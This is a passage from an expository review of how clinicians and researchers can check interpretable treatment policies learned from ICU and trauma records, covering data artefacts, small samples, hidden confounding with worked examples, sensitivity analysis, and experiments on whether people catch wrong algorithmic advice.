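| Stays that ended in survival | On a vasopressor in the last block | On a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| 8,271 real stays ending in discharge | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| 1,714 real stays cut off by the time limit | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays under the policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The cut-off probably contributed, as the second row suggests. The four-hour blocks probably did too, because the program recorded only the highest vasopressor dose in each. A patient who came off the drug in the first hour of a block and left in the fourth counts as discharged on it. But the policy also gives vasopressors more often than clinicians do, so part of the difference between the real and simulated stays comes from the policy rather than from errors in the model.

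These design choices are still common. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only four-hour blocks. When they compared block lengths, they kept the 80-hour window and gave the full reward to patients alive at the end of it. Policies learned from one-hour and two-hour blocks did best overall, as long as the model of clinicians' choices stayed fixed during learning. Shorter blocks would also separate the last dose from the discharge more clearly, though they reduce the effective sample size.

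The aggressive doses seem to come from small samples. In the heart surgery patient's state, all six patients who received the policy's dose survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the usual treatment. If the higher dose made no difference, all six would still survive about 60% of the time. Six is just above the AI Clinician's minimum of five patients.

Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states where clinicians had least often chosen the treatment the policy recommended. Clinicians had chosen it an average of 6.4 times per state, compared with 154.5 times for their most common choice. That most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states, but the policy recommended one in 87 of them, and a large dose in 49. Because the states were selected for rare recommendations, these results don't prove that small samples explain the policy's high doses elsewhere.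 However, the states account for 26.2% of the steps in the training data, which is too large a share to dismiss.

The paper does not report a corrected policy, so readers cannot tell how much the advice would change if researchers handled the cut-off records properly or required data from more patients to support each dose.

### What the choice of cases leaves out

Both searches look for extremes, so they can show that a fault exists but not how common it is. The search for aggressive advice also cannot find undertreatment, such as minimal treatment for the sickest patients. A team could easily add a search for rare, unusually mild advice.

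The review should also include some randomly chosen patients. If a fault affects 5% of patients, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, while a sample of three has a 14% chance. These are upper limits on the chance of detecting the fault, because the reviewer still has to recognise it.

Reviewers can also create hypothetical cases by changing one measurement and checking how the recommended dose changes. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) raised the lactate of sepsis patients in 15 steps while keeping their other measurements as recorded. A model trained to imitate clinicians recommended about 15% less treatment at moderate to high lactate than at the lowest level, although guidelines call for more support as lactate rises. A second model recommended about 10% more. The imitating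 model had scored better on standard measures, with doses closer to the clinicians' and an estimated value of 65.29, against 63.43 for the second model.

Ren and Liao blame records of patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment to begin comfort care. That is plausible, but they could not test it because the data did not identify those patients. They also combined fluids and vasopressors into one figure, so readers cannot tell which of the two fell. And a patient with very high lactate but otherwise unchanged measurements may not resemble anyone a doctor would meet. The probe is still an easy way to find a dose that moves in the wrong direction. With a decision tree, a reviewer can find such a dose by reading the tree.

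### Past patients who sway the estimate

A further way to choose cases is to look for the records that most affect the policy's estimated value. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, define the influence of record j as

influence(j) = |V₋ⱼ − V| / |V|

where V is the estimated value and V₋ⱼ is the estimate without that record. A record here is a single transition, meaning one patient's state, treatment and next state. Transitions tend to have high influence when few similar ones exist and when they lead to unusual rewards.

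Researchers tried this on low blood pressure in intensive care, using 6,863 transitions from 346 patients. For each patient, the policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar cases. An intensive care doctor reviewed the six transitions that each changed the estimate by more than 5%.

One transition had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure had suddenly dropped, but nobody had treated it. The patient was alert and passing normal amounts of urine, and the pressure was stable before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, harmless dip. In another case, a patient had clearly deteriorated but apparently received no treatment until the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong timestamp. The researchers replaced the low reading with the last normal one, 80 mm Hg, and moved the late fluid treatments one step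 earlier, after which neither transition was influential.

A team that finds a bad record can also remove it and recalculate, limit the estimate to patients the record does not affect, or declare the estimate unreliable. The team does not need a doctor to see that the data cannot support the evaluation if an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment.

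Reviewers may correct only the inconvenient records, so they should not know whether a record raises or lowers the policy's value when they judge it. The method can also miss errors that many records share. For example, the time limit in the AI Clinician's data affected well over a thousand stays, each of which might have had very little influence by itself. Different estimators depend on different patients, so a team that reports three estimates has to repeat the search for each.

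### Comparing similar patients

In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) summarise the data with ten real patients, called prototypes. Their program uses the two prototypes most similar to a new patient to predict how clinicians would treat that patient. A reviewer can then compare current practice with the new policy for each prototype.

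They applied this to a rebuilt AI Clinician. One prototype was a relatively healthy patient, and clinicians usually gave such patients no treatment, but the policy recommended fluids. For two other prototypes, the policy recommended moderate fluids with a low vasopressor dose. Clinicians never gave that combination to patients like them, so the estimated value does not reflect that advice. The prototypes also help explain why a policy of never treating anyone scored better than current practice. Patients who resembled a prototype with aggressive treatment, and who were probably at higher risk of dying, almost never went untreated, so most of them were excluded from the estimate.

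The simpler description of clinicians' choices predicted their treatment correctly 57% of the time, compared with 62% for a neural network that also used the patient's history. In a simulator with known policy values, the value estimate was off by an average of 0.46 with ten prototypes and 0.40 with a standard neural network, on a scale from −1 to +1. Both errors are large, so the prototypes are more useful for finding gaps in the data than for deciding whether a policy is better than current practice.

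Doctors can also check whether patients whom a program treats as similar really are. Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) did this in *Effects of Epileptiform Activity on Discharge Outcome in Critically Ill Patients*, a study of how seizure-like brain activity affects recovery. They gave three neurologists the admission summaries for three randomly chosen groups of 11 or 12 matched patients. The program had not used these summaries, so they could reveal differences it had missed.

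The neurologists, all co-authors, found no problem serious enough to reject a group. But the study required patients in a sound group to have a similar risk of heavy seizure-like activity, and within one group the neurologists' estimates ranged from 0–20% to 80–100%. They noted the variation but still accepted the group. They also disagreed about individual patients. For one man in his eighties, their three estimates were 80–100%, 60–80% and 20–40%. Three groups are also too few to judge the rest by. If half of all the groups were flawed, three chosen at random would all be sound one time in eight.

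This kind of check matters more for the treatment policy that Parikh and colleagues later built for such patients. The policy combines the dosing rules that doctors followed for similar patients who did well, so putting a patient in the wrong group can directly change someone else's recommended dose.

### Why a readable rule still needs case review

Doctors would have spotted the problem with the advice for the heart surgery patient faster by reading a short rule than by reading her chart. Few intensive care doctors would accept a line in a rule that gives 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor to patients with nearly normal measurements. By reading the whole rule, they can also check the advice for every kind of patient, including those whom no search would have picked.

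But a rule contains only treatments, and the simulated discharges of patients still on vasopressors were predictions. Suppose researchers fit a small tree to the same faulty data, and one line gives a vasopressor when blood pressure is below 60. Doctors would probably approve it. The line could be sound treatment even if its estimated benefit was badly wrong, and its wording would not reveal the error. The hypotension displays of expected changes and next regions help somewhat, but they show averages, and none shows what treatment patients were on when they left.

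A rule for a single decision, such as the septic shock tree, has no course to simulate, but its estimated benefit depends partly on a model that predicts each patient's outcome on each drug. Reviewers could read the charts of the patients whose predicted outcomes differ most between drugs and judge whether a change of drug could plausibly have made that much difference.

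## Confounding that the rule does not show

The AI Clinician had no variable for the tumour that killed the man with lung cancer, but a reviewer could find it in his notes. Sometimes the missing fact isn't in the notes either. A doctor thinks a patient looks grey, or hears from a nurse that she was much better an hour ago, and treats her accordingly without writing down why. If such a fact also affects survival, it is an unmeasured confounder, and comparing treated and untreated patients can give a wrong estimate of the treatment's effect. A short rule shows who will get a treatment, but not whether past patients did well because of that treatment or because they were less ill to begin with.

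### Two drugs and 1,000 identical records

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records. Half have a mild form of an illness and half a severe form. Doctors can tell the two forms apart at the bedside, but the hospital doesn't record the difference, so a rule based on the records must recommend the same treatment for all 1,000.

The first example is a drug that lowers mortality from 10% to 8% in mild cases and from 50% to 40% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 20% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe ones.

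| Helpful drug | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 8 | 400 | 40 |
| Severe | 400 | 160 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18.0%) |

Mortality is almost twice as high among treated patients, so an algorithm trained only on the records will learn not to treat. But 24% of patients would die if everyone got the drug, compared with 30% if nobody did. Under current practice 258 patients die, and 300 would die if the hospital followed the rule. A clinician may well catch this error, because the rule withholds a drug that doctors trust most for their sickest patients.

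Now suppose a drug raises mortality from 10% to 12% in mild cases and from 50% to 55% in severe ones. Doctors believe it works but is hard on frail patients, so they give it to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones.

| Harmful drug | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 48 | 100 | 10 |
| Severe | 100 | 55 | 400 | 200 |
| All | 500 | 103 (20.6%) | 500 | 210 (42.0%) |

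The drug now seems to halve mortality, and the algorithm will recommend it for everyone. True mortality is 33.5% if everyone gets the drug and 30% if nobody does. A clinician who expects the drug to help will approve this rule, probably quickly, since it is short and agrees with experience.

The statistical checks would not stop it either. Each treatment has 500 patients, and the apparent benefit of 21.4 points is more than seven times its standard error. The doubly robust score does not help. Even if its two models match the recorded data exactly (half of these patients get the drug, and 20.6% of those who get it die), the estimated mortality on the drug will still be 20.6%.

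### Results that look wrong, and results that don't

The best-known case of a readable model exposing this kind of bias concerns pneumonia. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model in which asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's predicted risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their mortality. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in particular danger. Doctors could see the mistake because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and the model displayed the effect of asthma separately.

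They needed both the display and the prior knowledge to notice the bias. If the bias had made asthma look a little more dangerous than it is, the display would have been just as clear, but probably nobody would have objected.

Sepsis research has a similar warning sign. Ji and colleagues note that a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors, has sometimes had a high estimated value relative to current practice under the same evaluation methods that researchers use to justify learned policies. They blame incomplete adjustment for severity, the same problem as with the helpful drug. No committee would approve withholding all drugs in sepsis, but many intensive care doctors would find it reasonable to give somewhat less of each, and a policy that did so would gain from the same bias. So if the zero-drug policy scores well, reviewers should also distrust the scores of the moderate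 policies.

Hormone therapy after the menopause was a real example of the harmful drug, at least for the heart. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) recounts how observational research suggested that it lowered the incidence of coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. A large randomised trial then found more heart disease among women who took it, and prescriptions fell by 80%. One common explanation for the conflicting results is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better. Before the trial, a committee would probably have approved the rule "offer hormones after the menopause to protect the heart", since many of its members would already have been prescribing them.

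### How much hidden bias would change the advice

Nobody can measure an unrecorded factor from the records, but researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be to change a conclusion. This is sensitivity analysis. The version that most work on treatment policies uses, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far a hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given the records and the hidden factor) / (odds given the records alone) ≤ Γ

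The odds are the chance of treatment divided by the chance of no treatment. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. In both examples, the records alone give a 50% chance of treatment, which is odds of 1. The doctors' real odds were 0.25 for patients with a 20% chance and 4 for those with an 80% chance. Both differ from 1 by a factor of 4, so both examples need Γ = 4. Paul Rosenbaum's older model instead compares two patients with the same record, so the same examples would need Γ = 4/0.25 = 16. A committee that receives a value of Γ should ask which definition the value is based on.

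The limit on the odds becomes a limit on the importance weights. If the records give a patient probability e of the treatment received, the usual weight is 1/e, and the correct weight can lie anywhere from

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(1/e − 1)

With e = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the weights range from 1.25 to 5. Those two limits are the correct weights for patients who had an 80% and a 20% chance of treatment, respectively. The researchers don't know which weight each patient should get, so they work out the worst and best cases.

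For the harmful drug, the weights of the 500 treated patients must add up to 1,000, which at the extremes means 100 patients with a weight of 5 and 400 with 1.25. In the worst case all 100 heavy weights belong to patients who died. Mortality if everyone got the drug would then be (100 × 5 + 3 × 1.25)/1,000, or 50.4%. In the best case they all belong to survivors, and it would be 103 × 1.25/1,000, or 12.9%. The same calculation for other values of Γ gives these ranges:

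| Γ | Mortality if everyone gets the harmful drug | Mortality if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 42.0% |
| 1.5 | 17.2% to 25.8% | 35.0% to 51.7% |
| 2 | 15.5% to 30.9% | 31.5% to 56.5% |
| 4 | 12.9% to 50.4% | 26.3% to 63.8% |

The two ranges first meet at Γ = 2.04. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes this threshold, the smallest Γ that could overturn a conclusion, as a common way to report the analysis. In a report to clinicians, it could read, "This advice may be wrong if doctors used unrecorded information that doubled or halved the odds of treatment." The threshold for the helpful drug is 1.87.

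The ranges widen quickly because the model limits only how strongly the hidden factor affects treatment, so the factor could predict death perfectly. In the example, severity only partly predicts death, so the true mortality of 33.5% is well below the worst case.

### Policies that allow for hidden bias

Some researchers build these bounds into the learning. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) traces the approach from a 2006 model by the statistician Zhiqiang Tan to Kallus and Zhou's method. That method looks for the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as treating nobody, and keeps the baseline if no policy beats it in the worst case. If Γ was large enough, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error. The method also works with decision trees, so a robust policy can still be readable.

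Kallus and Zhou tested it on the hormone data. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure plus an artificial bonus for taking hormones, and they varied the size of the bonus. With a moderate bonus, standard methods produced policies that did worse than giving hormones to nobody, while the robust policies did better for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, almost everyone benefited from treatment, and the robust policies did worse than a standard one because they recommended hormones less often.

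The choice of objective matters as much as Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops one version of its method for the best worst-case outcome and another for the best worst-case improvement over a baseline policy. For the harmful drug at Γ = 4, worst-case mortality is 50.4% if everyone gets it and 63.8% if nobody does. A method that minimises worst-case mortality, such as that of Hess and colleagues, would therefore recommend the harmful drug, even though Γ = 4 allows for exactly the right amount of confounding. A method that requires a guaranteed improvement over treating nobody would not recommend it. Hess and colleagues describe the two goals as equivalent, but here they lead to opposite advice. The second method's advice also depends on the baseline. If the baseline were treating everyone, the method would keep the drug, because it is also impossible to establish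 from the records that stopping it is safe.

Hess and colleagues' method helps in many simulations. With strong confounding (Γ = 6), it beat a random policy by 0.89 points, compared with 0.18 for the better of two standard methods, but with Γ = 2 the standard methods did slightly better. The researchers also deliberately added confounding to a randomised stroke trial of aspirin, heparin, both and neither. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed the blood pressure variable. Their policy did best with Γ set to 24, although these deletions could have shifted the treatment odds by a factor of about three at most. The best-performing setting is therefore a poor guide to the actual confounding, and a hospital with only its own records could not find that setting.

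The bounds soon become too wide to use over a series of decisions, which is another reason to prefer rules for a single decision. If patients have a 50% chance of treatment each time, the largest permitted weight for one decision is Γ times the smallest. With Γ = 2, the largest is 32 times the smallest after five decisions and 1,024 times after ten. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) therefore concentrates on problems where hidden factors mainly affect a single decision. In its sepsis simulator, the bounds could separate a policy with antibiotics from one without them up to Γ = 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a cruder method. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) applies robust bounds to real sepsis records, on the grounds that doctors probably used information missing from the database.

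### Asking clinicians about Γ

Clinicians are better placed to judge Γ than an estimated benefit, because Γ describes their own choices. They need to say how much their decisions depend on things the hospital never recorded, but not whether the drug works.

Kallus and Zhou suggest using recorded variables to judge how strong unrecorded confounding might be. Researchers leave out one variable at a time and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, leaving out most variables changed the odds by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, although age had a larger effect. Clinicians can then say whether the hospital might have failed to record anything equally important. If so, a policy learned with Γ = 1.05 would be risky, since its worst case was much worse than the baseline when the confounding was between 1.1 and 1.2. A policy learned with Γ = 1.14 was safe up to 1.2 and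 lost little benefit if there was less confounding.

This benchmark may be far too low in intensive care, where the missing factor could be a doctor's whole impression of the patient. A more direct approach would be to describe a line of the rule to doctors and ask, "Out of 100 patients like this, how many would you treat if they looked well to you, and how many if they looked ill?" If the answers are 20 and 80, and doctors treated half of such patients overall, Γ is 4. Converting a proposed Γ back into percentages also helps. If 10% of similar patients receive a treatment, Γ = 4 means that doctors could treat as few as 3% of some of these patients and as many as 31% of others.

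Several clinicians should each choose a value of Γ separately, before they learn what the rule recommends or which value would overturn it. Otherwise they might be tempted to pick a Γ just small enough not to overturn a rule they like.

### Two trees for the injured spleen

In 2025, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and MIT published two studies of readable policy trees for trauma care, one with two trees and the other with one. Both studies drew on the same national US registry, used doubly robust scores and kept half the patients for testing. The registry lacks facts that surgeons rely on, and these gaps could explain much of the trees' advice.

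*Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma* (Panossian, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied 54,345 patients with an injured spleen. Doctors observed 83.8% of them, removed the spleen in 13.1%, and used embolisation, which blocks the bleeding artery through a catheter, in 3.1%. The researchers fitted separate trees for patients with very low blood pressure and for the rest. The shock index in the trees is heart rate divided by systolic pressure, and injury grades run from 1 to 5.

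| Systolic pressure on arrival | Other conditions | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Shock index below 1.551 | Embolisation |
| Below 70 | Shock index 1.551 or more, no red cells in the first hour | Embolisation |
| Below 70 | Shock index 1.551 or more, red cells in the first hour | Remove the spleen |
| 70 or more | Grade 4 or 5 | Embolisation |
| 70 or more | Grade 1 to 3, shock index 1.181 or more | Embolisation |
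| 70 or more | Grade 1 to 3, shock index below 1.181 | Observation |

The predicted gains are very large. Hospital mortality would fall from 36.46% to 18.4% in patients with a pressure below 70, and from 7.60% to 4.97% in the others.

In the low-pressure group, the tree would assign about 74% of patients to embolisation, but only 88 of 1,366 (6%) had received it. Of the 273 patients in the first row's leaf, 21 had embolisation and three of those 21 died. Besides these small numbers, another problem is that embolisation takes time and usually a trip to another room, so doctors are likely to choose it for patients who can wait. For example, two patients might arrive with a pressure of 65. One recovers after some fluid and goes for embolisation, while the other keeps getting worse and goes to the operating theatre. The registry has the same arrival pressure for both and no later readings. It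 also lacks signs of active bleeding on the CT scan and the timing of any deterioration, as Panossian and colleagues acknowledge. Embolisation could then look good, as the harmful drug did, because the patients who got it were less ill.

A surgeon would probably object to the first two rows, because guidelines call for immediate surgery in unstable patients. The fourth row would raise few objections, since doctors already use embolisation mainly for stable patients with grade 4 or 5 injuries. But the estimates behind all these rows come from the same registry and share its gaps, so a row that agrees with the guidelines could be just as biased as one that conflicts with them.

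Panossian and colleagues interpret the disagreement with the guideline as a sign that other strategies are viable for severely injured patients. That may be true, but someone would first have to rule out the simpler explanation.

### A tree for REBOA

REBOA is a balloon that a surgeon inflates inside the aorta to stop bleeding further down. *Can Artificial Intelligence Improve the Appropriate Use and Decrease the Misuse* (Bokenkamp, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied 100,615 patients in shock after blunt injury, of whom 803 received the balloon within four hours. Within 24 hours, 47% of those 803 died, compared with 21% of the others.

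The tree first splits patients by whether they have a pulse. Patients with a pulse and a measurable systolic pressure don't get the balloon. Those with a pulse but no measurable pressure get it if they score below 5 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15. On one branch, patients without a pulse get the balloon if they have no collapsed lung, a coma score below 6 and a systolic pressure below 68. Being able to read the rule is useful here, because a doctor will ask how someone without a pulse can have a systolic pressure at all. The program filled in missing values, which might explain the reading. Bokenkamp and colleagues suspect the same cause behind the tree's use of body mass index and oxygen saturation, which seem irrelevant.

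The paper's main claim is that following the tree would have lowered mortality among patients who had the balloon from 47% to 29%, largely by not giving them the balloon. Across all patients, the estimated reduction is 0.9 percentage points. Surgeons may have overused REBOA, as the paper concludes, but the 29% depends on the outcomes of patients who looked similar in the registry and did not get the balloon. Those patients were less badly hurt, with a median injury severity score of 21, compared with 34 for patients who got it.

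The tree doesn't use this score because a surgeon wouldn't know it when deciding. That justifies leaving it out of the tree but not out of the models that compare patients, because a surgeon can see that someone is terribly injured long before anyone calculates a score. The researchers could have adjusted for the score in the outcome and treatment models and still built the tree from bedside facts alone. Their table captions also cite the p-values as evidence that the two groups are very similar, but most of those values are below 0.001, which indicates that the groups differ.

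Neither trauma study reports a sensitivity analysis, but a rough one is easy to do here. Suppose all 803 patients had looked alike in the registry and the tree had withheld the balloon from all of them. A hidden factor that raised the odds of getting the balloon by a factor of 1.6 (47 divided by 29) among patients who would have died without it could explain the entire 18-point gain. Confounding of that size is plausible, given the 13-point gap in median injury score.

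Timing could bias the tree the other way. A patient who died ten minutes after arrival had little chance of getting a balloon and almost certainly counts as a death without one. Patients who got it had all lived long enough for someone to insert it. In the pulseless group above, estimated mortality falls from 95.9% to 87.9% with the tree's advice, and timing could produce a similar difference even if the balloon had no effect. The registry does not record when surgeons inserted or inflated the balloon, or how long it stayed inflated. It also lacks the result of the ultrasound scan for internal bleeding, which Bokenkamp and colleagues call critical. The definition of the study group also depends on later events, since some patients qualified by needing four units of blood in their first four hours.

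So even if the balloon had no effect on anyone, the two biases together could produce the tree's advice to withhold it from most patients and use it in some who are near death.

Bokenkamp and colleagues checked the tree for clinical logic and were prepared to adjust the data and repeat the analysis if anything looked inconsistent. They note that the result fits the usual reasons for using REBOA. This is weak support, because the surgeons whose decisions are in the records followed those same reasons. They present the tree as a proof of concept that is not ready for clinical use.

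### Can clinicians supply what the records lack?

Confounding can still matter even if doctors see the patient's severity for themselves and override the rule when it is wrong. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, point out that if doctors have useful information that the records lack, and used it when they treated past patients, then it influenced both treatment and outcome. This makes it an unmeasured confounder, so the estimated value of the rule is unreliable. A hospital can't easily claim both that the estimate is sound and that its doctors will improve on the rule with the same private knowledge they had before. It could make both claims if the doctors now have something new, such as a test that didn't exist when the hospital collected the data.

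Doctors' beliefs about the treatment also come partly from the practice that produced the records. On the ward with the harmful drug, they saw one in five treated patients die and two in five untreated ones, so they would remember the drug as effective. When the doctors approve a rule that recommends it, their approval comes from the same 1,000 patients as the algorithm's recommendation, though the committee may count the two as separate evidence. The doctors might do better than the algorithm if they compared severe cases only with other severe cases (55% died with the drug and 50% without), but that difference is hard to notice from memory, with only 100 treated severe cases.

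A reviewer's agreement with a rule is stronger evidence when it is based on something other than the treatment patterns in the data. For example, a doctor may know from laboratory work how a drug affects the heart, or may have worked in a hospital that gave it mainly to severe cases. Reviewers could write down why they expect a treatment to help, and the team could give less weight to "it works in my experience" than to a trial or a known mechanism.

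Robust methods also don't show whether a policy does better than doctors. Stensrud and colleagues note that Kallus and Zhou's guarantee applies only to baselines that depend on recorded facts. Doctors also use unrecorded ones, so a policy guaranteed to beat "treat nobody" could still do worse than the doctors it replaces.

Stensrud and colleagues propose a policy that uses the doctor's intended treatment along with the patient's records. The doctor states this intention before seeing the policy's advice. For each kind of patient, the policy then recommends following the ordinary rule, following the doctor, or doing the opposite of what the doctor intended. With correct inputs, it does at least as well as both the ordinary rule and the doctors. This guarantee no longer holds if doctors override the policy as they please, and it may fail if they start to choose differently because they know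 the policy uses their answers. Ordinary records are not enough to estimate such a policy, but a randomised trial can provide the missing information.

### What randomised data add

If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, about half of the mild cases and half of the severe cases will get it, whether or not anyone records severity. The expected death rates in the two groups are therefore the true rates with and without treatment. In a trial of the helpful drug with 500 patients in each group, the expected number of deaths is 120 with treatment (24%) and 150 without (30%). For the harmful drug, the expected rates are 33.5% with treatment and 30% without.

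In a trial of 1,000 patients, the harmful drug's extra 3.5 points of mortality is only about 1.2 standard errors, which is too small to detect reliably. A trial would need about 5,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even the smaller trial, however, would almost certainly rule out the 21.4-point benefit that the records suggest.

A trial is also useful in combination with the records, as Stensrud and colleagues explain. For the helpful drug, a trial gives 24% mortality if everyone gets it, and the records show 33.6% among the half whom doctors chose to treat. Among the half whom doctors left untreated, mortality with the drug would therefore be

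(24% − 0.5 × 33.6%) / 0.5 = 14.4%

These patients had a mortality of 18% without the drug, so they would have done better with it. The treated half had a mortality of 33.6%, and the same calculation gives 42% if they had gone without the drug. The advice is therefore to treat everyone, whatever the doctor intended. If the drug had helped severe cases and harmed mild ones, the calculation could have favored following the doctors' choices. The calculation works only if the trial and the records cover the same kind of patients. Researchers can avoid that assumption by asking doctors for their choice before randomizing patients in the trial.

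Most trials are too small to check every line of a rule, so researchers may want to correct the records with a trial's overall result. *The R.O.A.D. to clinical trial emulation* (Bertsimas, Koulouras and colleagues, 2025), whose co-author Dimitris Bertsimas also co-wrote both trauma studies, did this for chemotherapy after surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. The paper explains that sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, for reasons that datasets may not include, and that this can make a useful treatment look useless or harmful. REBOA may have looked worse than it is for the same reason.

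Their method selects patients from the records to resemble those in a Japanese trial of 300 people. After five years, 49.5% of the trial patients who had chemotherapy were alive and free of disease, compared with 38.7% of those who did not. If the model predicts 44% with chemotherapy, the researchers increase the weight given to treated patients who did well, until the prediction reaches 49.5%. They then fit a tree to find who benefits most.

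Bertsimas and colleagues write that this adjustment eliminates the effect of unobserved confounding. It can do that for the average, but a tree depends on differences between groups. If chemotherapy adds 10 points of survival in each of two equally large leaves, but unrecorded severity hides the whole benefit in one of them, the records show gains of 0 and 10 points, an average of 5. Adding 5 points to both leaves makes the average match the trial, but the leaves then show gains of 5 and 15. Both are wrong, and the tree still shows a difference that doesn't exist. The researchers had the trial's designers check the estimated effects against the trial's patients, which is a much stronger test than matching one average. For a rule with several lines, reviewers should ask for that comparison for each line, even though the intervals will be wide.

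## Whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations

The true number of faults in the 19 hypotension regions is unknown, so nobody can say how many the clinicians who read them missed. Experimenters can measure how often people miss faults by deliberately giving them wrong advice and counting how many act on it. The results range from doctors who stopped most of the dangerous doses they saw to radiologists who followed most of the wrong suggestions. Some causes of this variation can be identified, and they matter to any hospital that plans to rely on a committee to review rules.

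### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

The most direct test of transparency used apartment prices rather than medical decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four randomised experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated prices with help from a formula. Some people saw the formula and its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everybody saw all eight facts about each apartment, and almost all the predictions were the same in every version, so differences in behaviour should come from how the formula was presented.

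In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and then assessed 12 new ones. Those given a formula guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-variable formula guessed its output best, which is good evidence that people can read a short rule. But they followed it no more closely than people followed an eight-variable black box. On ordinary apartments, following it would have improved their estimates, because its predictions were more accurate than people's adjusted versions of them.

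The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula greatly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula again estimated the sale price less accurately, and people who had no formula at all did better than those who had one. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results.

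Information overload seems to be why people who saw the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth experiment, this disadvantage almost disappeared among people who saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they knew there would be a formula. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that making an estimate first helped people notice the odd layouts. That is plausible, but this experiment also had a shorter practice round and mixed the odd apartments in with the others, so the early estimate may not explain all of the improvement.

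The formula was visibly flawed because nothing in it compared bathrooms with bedrooms. Someone asked to criticise the formula might have noticed this within a minute, but the participants were asked to price one apartment after another. Although they could see the whole rule, their task was more like a doctor's work with individual patients than a committee's review of a policy. They were also laypeople paid a few dollars to work online, and an estate agent might have questioned the third bathroom regardless of what the screen showed.

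### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested 220 American clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, in August 2019. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 scenarios built from five invented patients. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 showed a list of five drugs, supposedly from a machine-learning model, with one drug as the top recommendation. In four of the 12, the top drug was one that a panel of five experts considered a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, though the other four drugs on the list were reasonable.

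A choice scored 1 if the panel rated it best, 0.5 if fair and 0 if poor. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. Always choosing the top drug would have scored 0.667, so clinicians missed most of the possible benefit of correct advice.

The researchers also varied the explanation that came with the advice:

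| Explanation | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo (a statement that the advice used diagnosis codes) | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules relevant to the patient | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The best-known result, 0.262, is the only figure in the last column significantly below the unaided score. To tell whether the explanation made wrong advice more harmful, this result has to be compared with the score for wrong advice alone, 0.298. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345), so the result does not show that the explanation added harm. Each figure in that column comes from at most 220 decisions, one per clinician. It is safer to conclude that no explanation helped clinicians overcome wrong advice.

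Of the material in the experiment, the prescribing rules most resemble a readable policy. Two specialists wrote them, and a typical rule was to prefer sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Wrong recommendations did the least damage when accompanied by these rules, perhaps because clinicians could see that the recommended drug broke one of them. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment would be worth repeating with more people.

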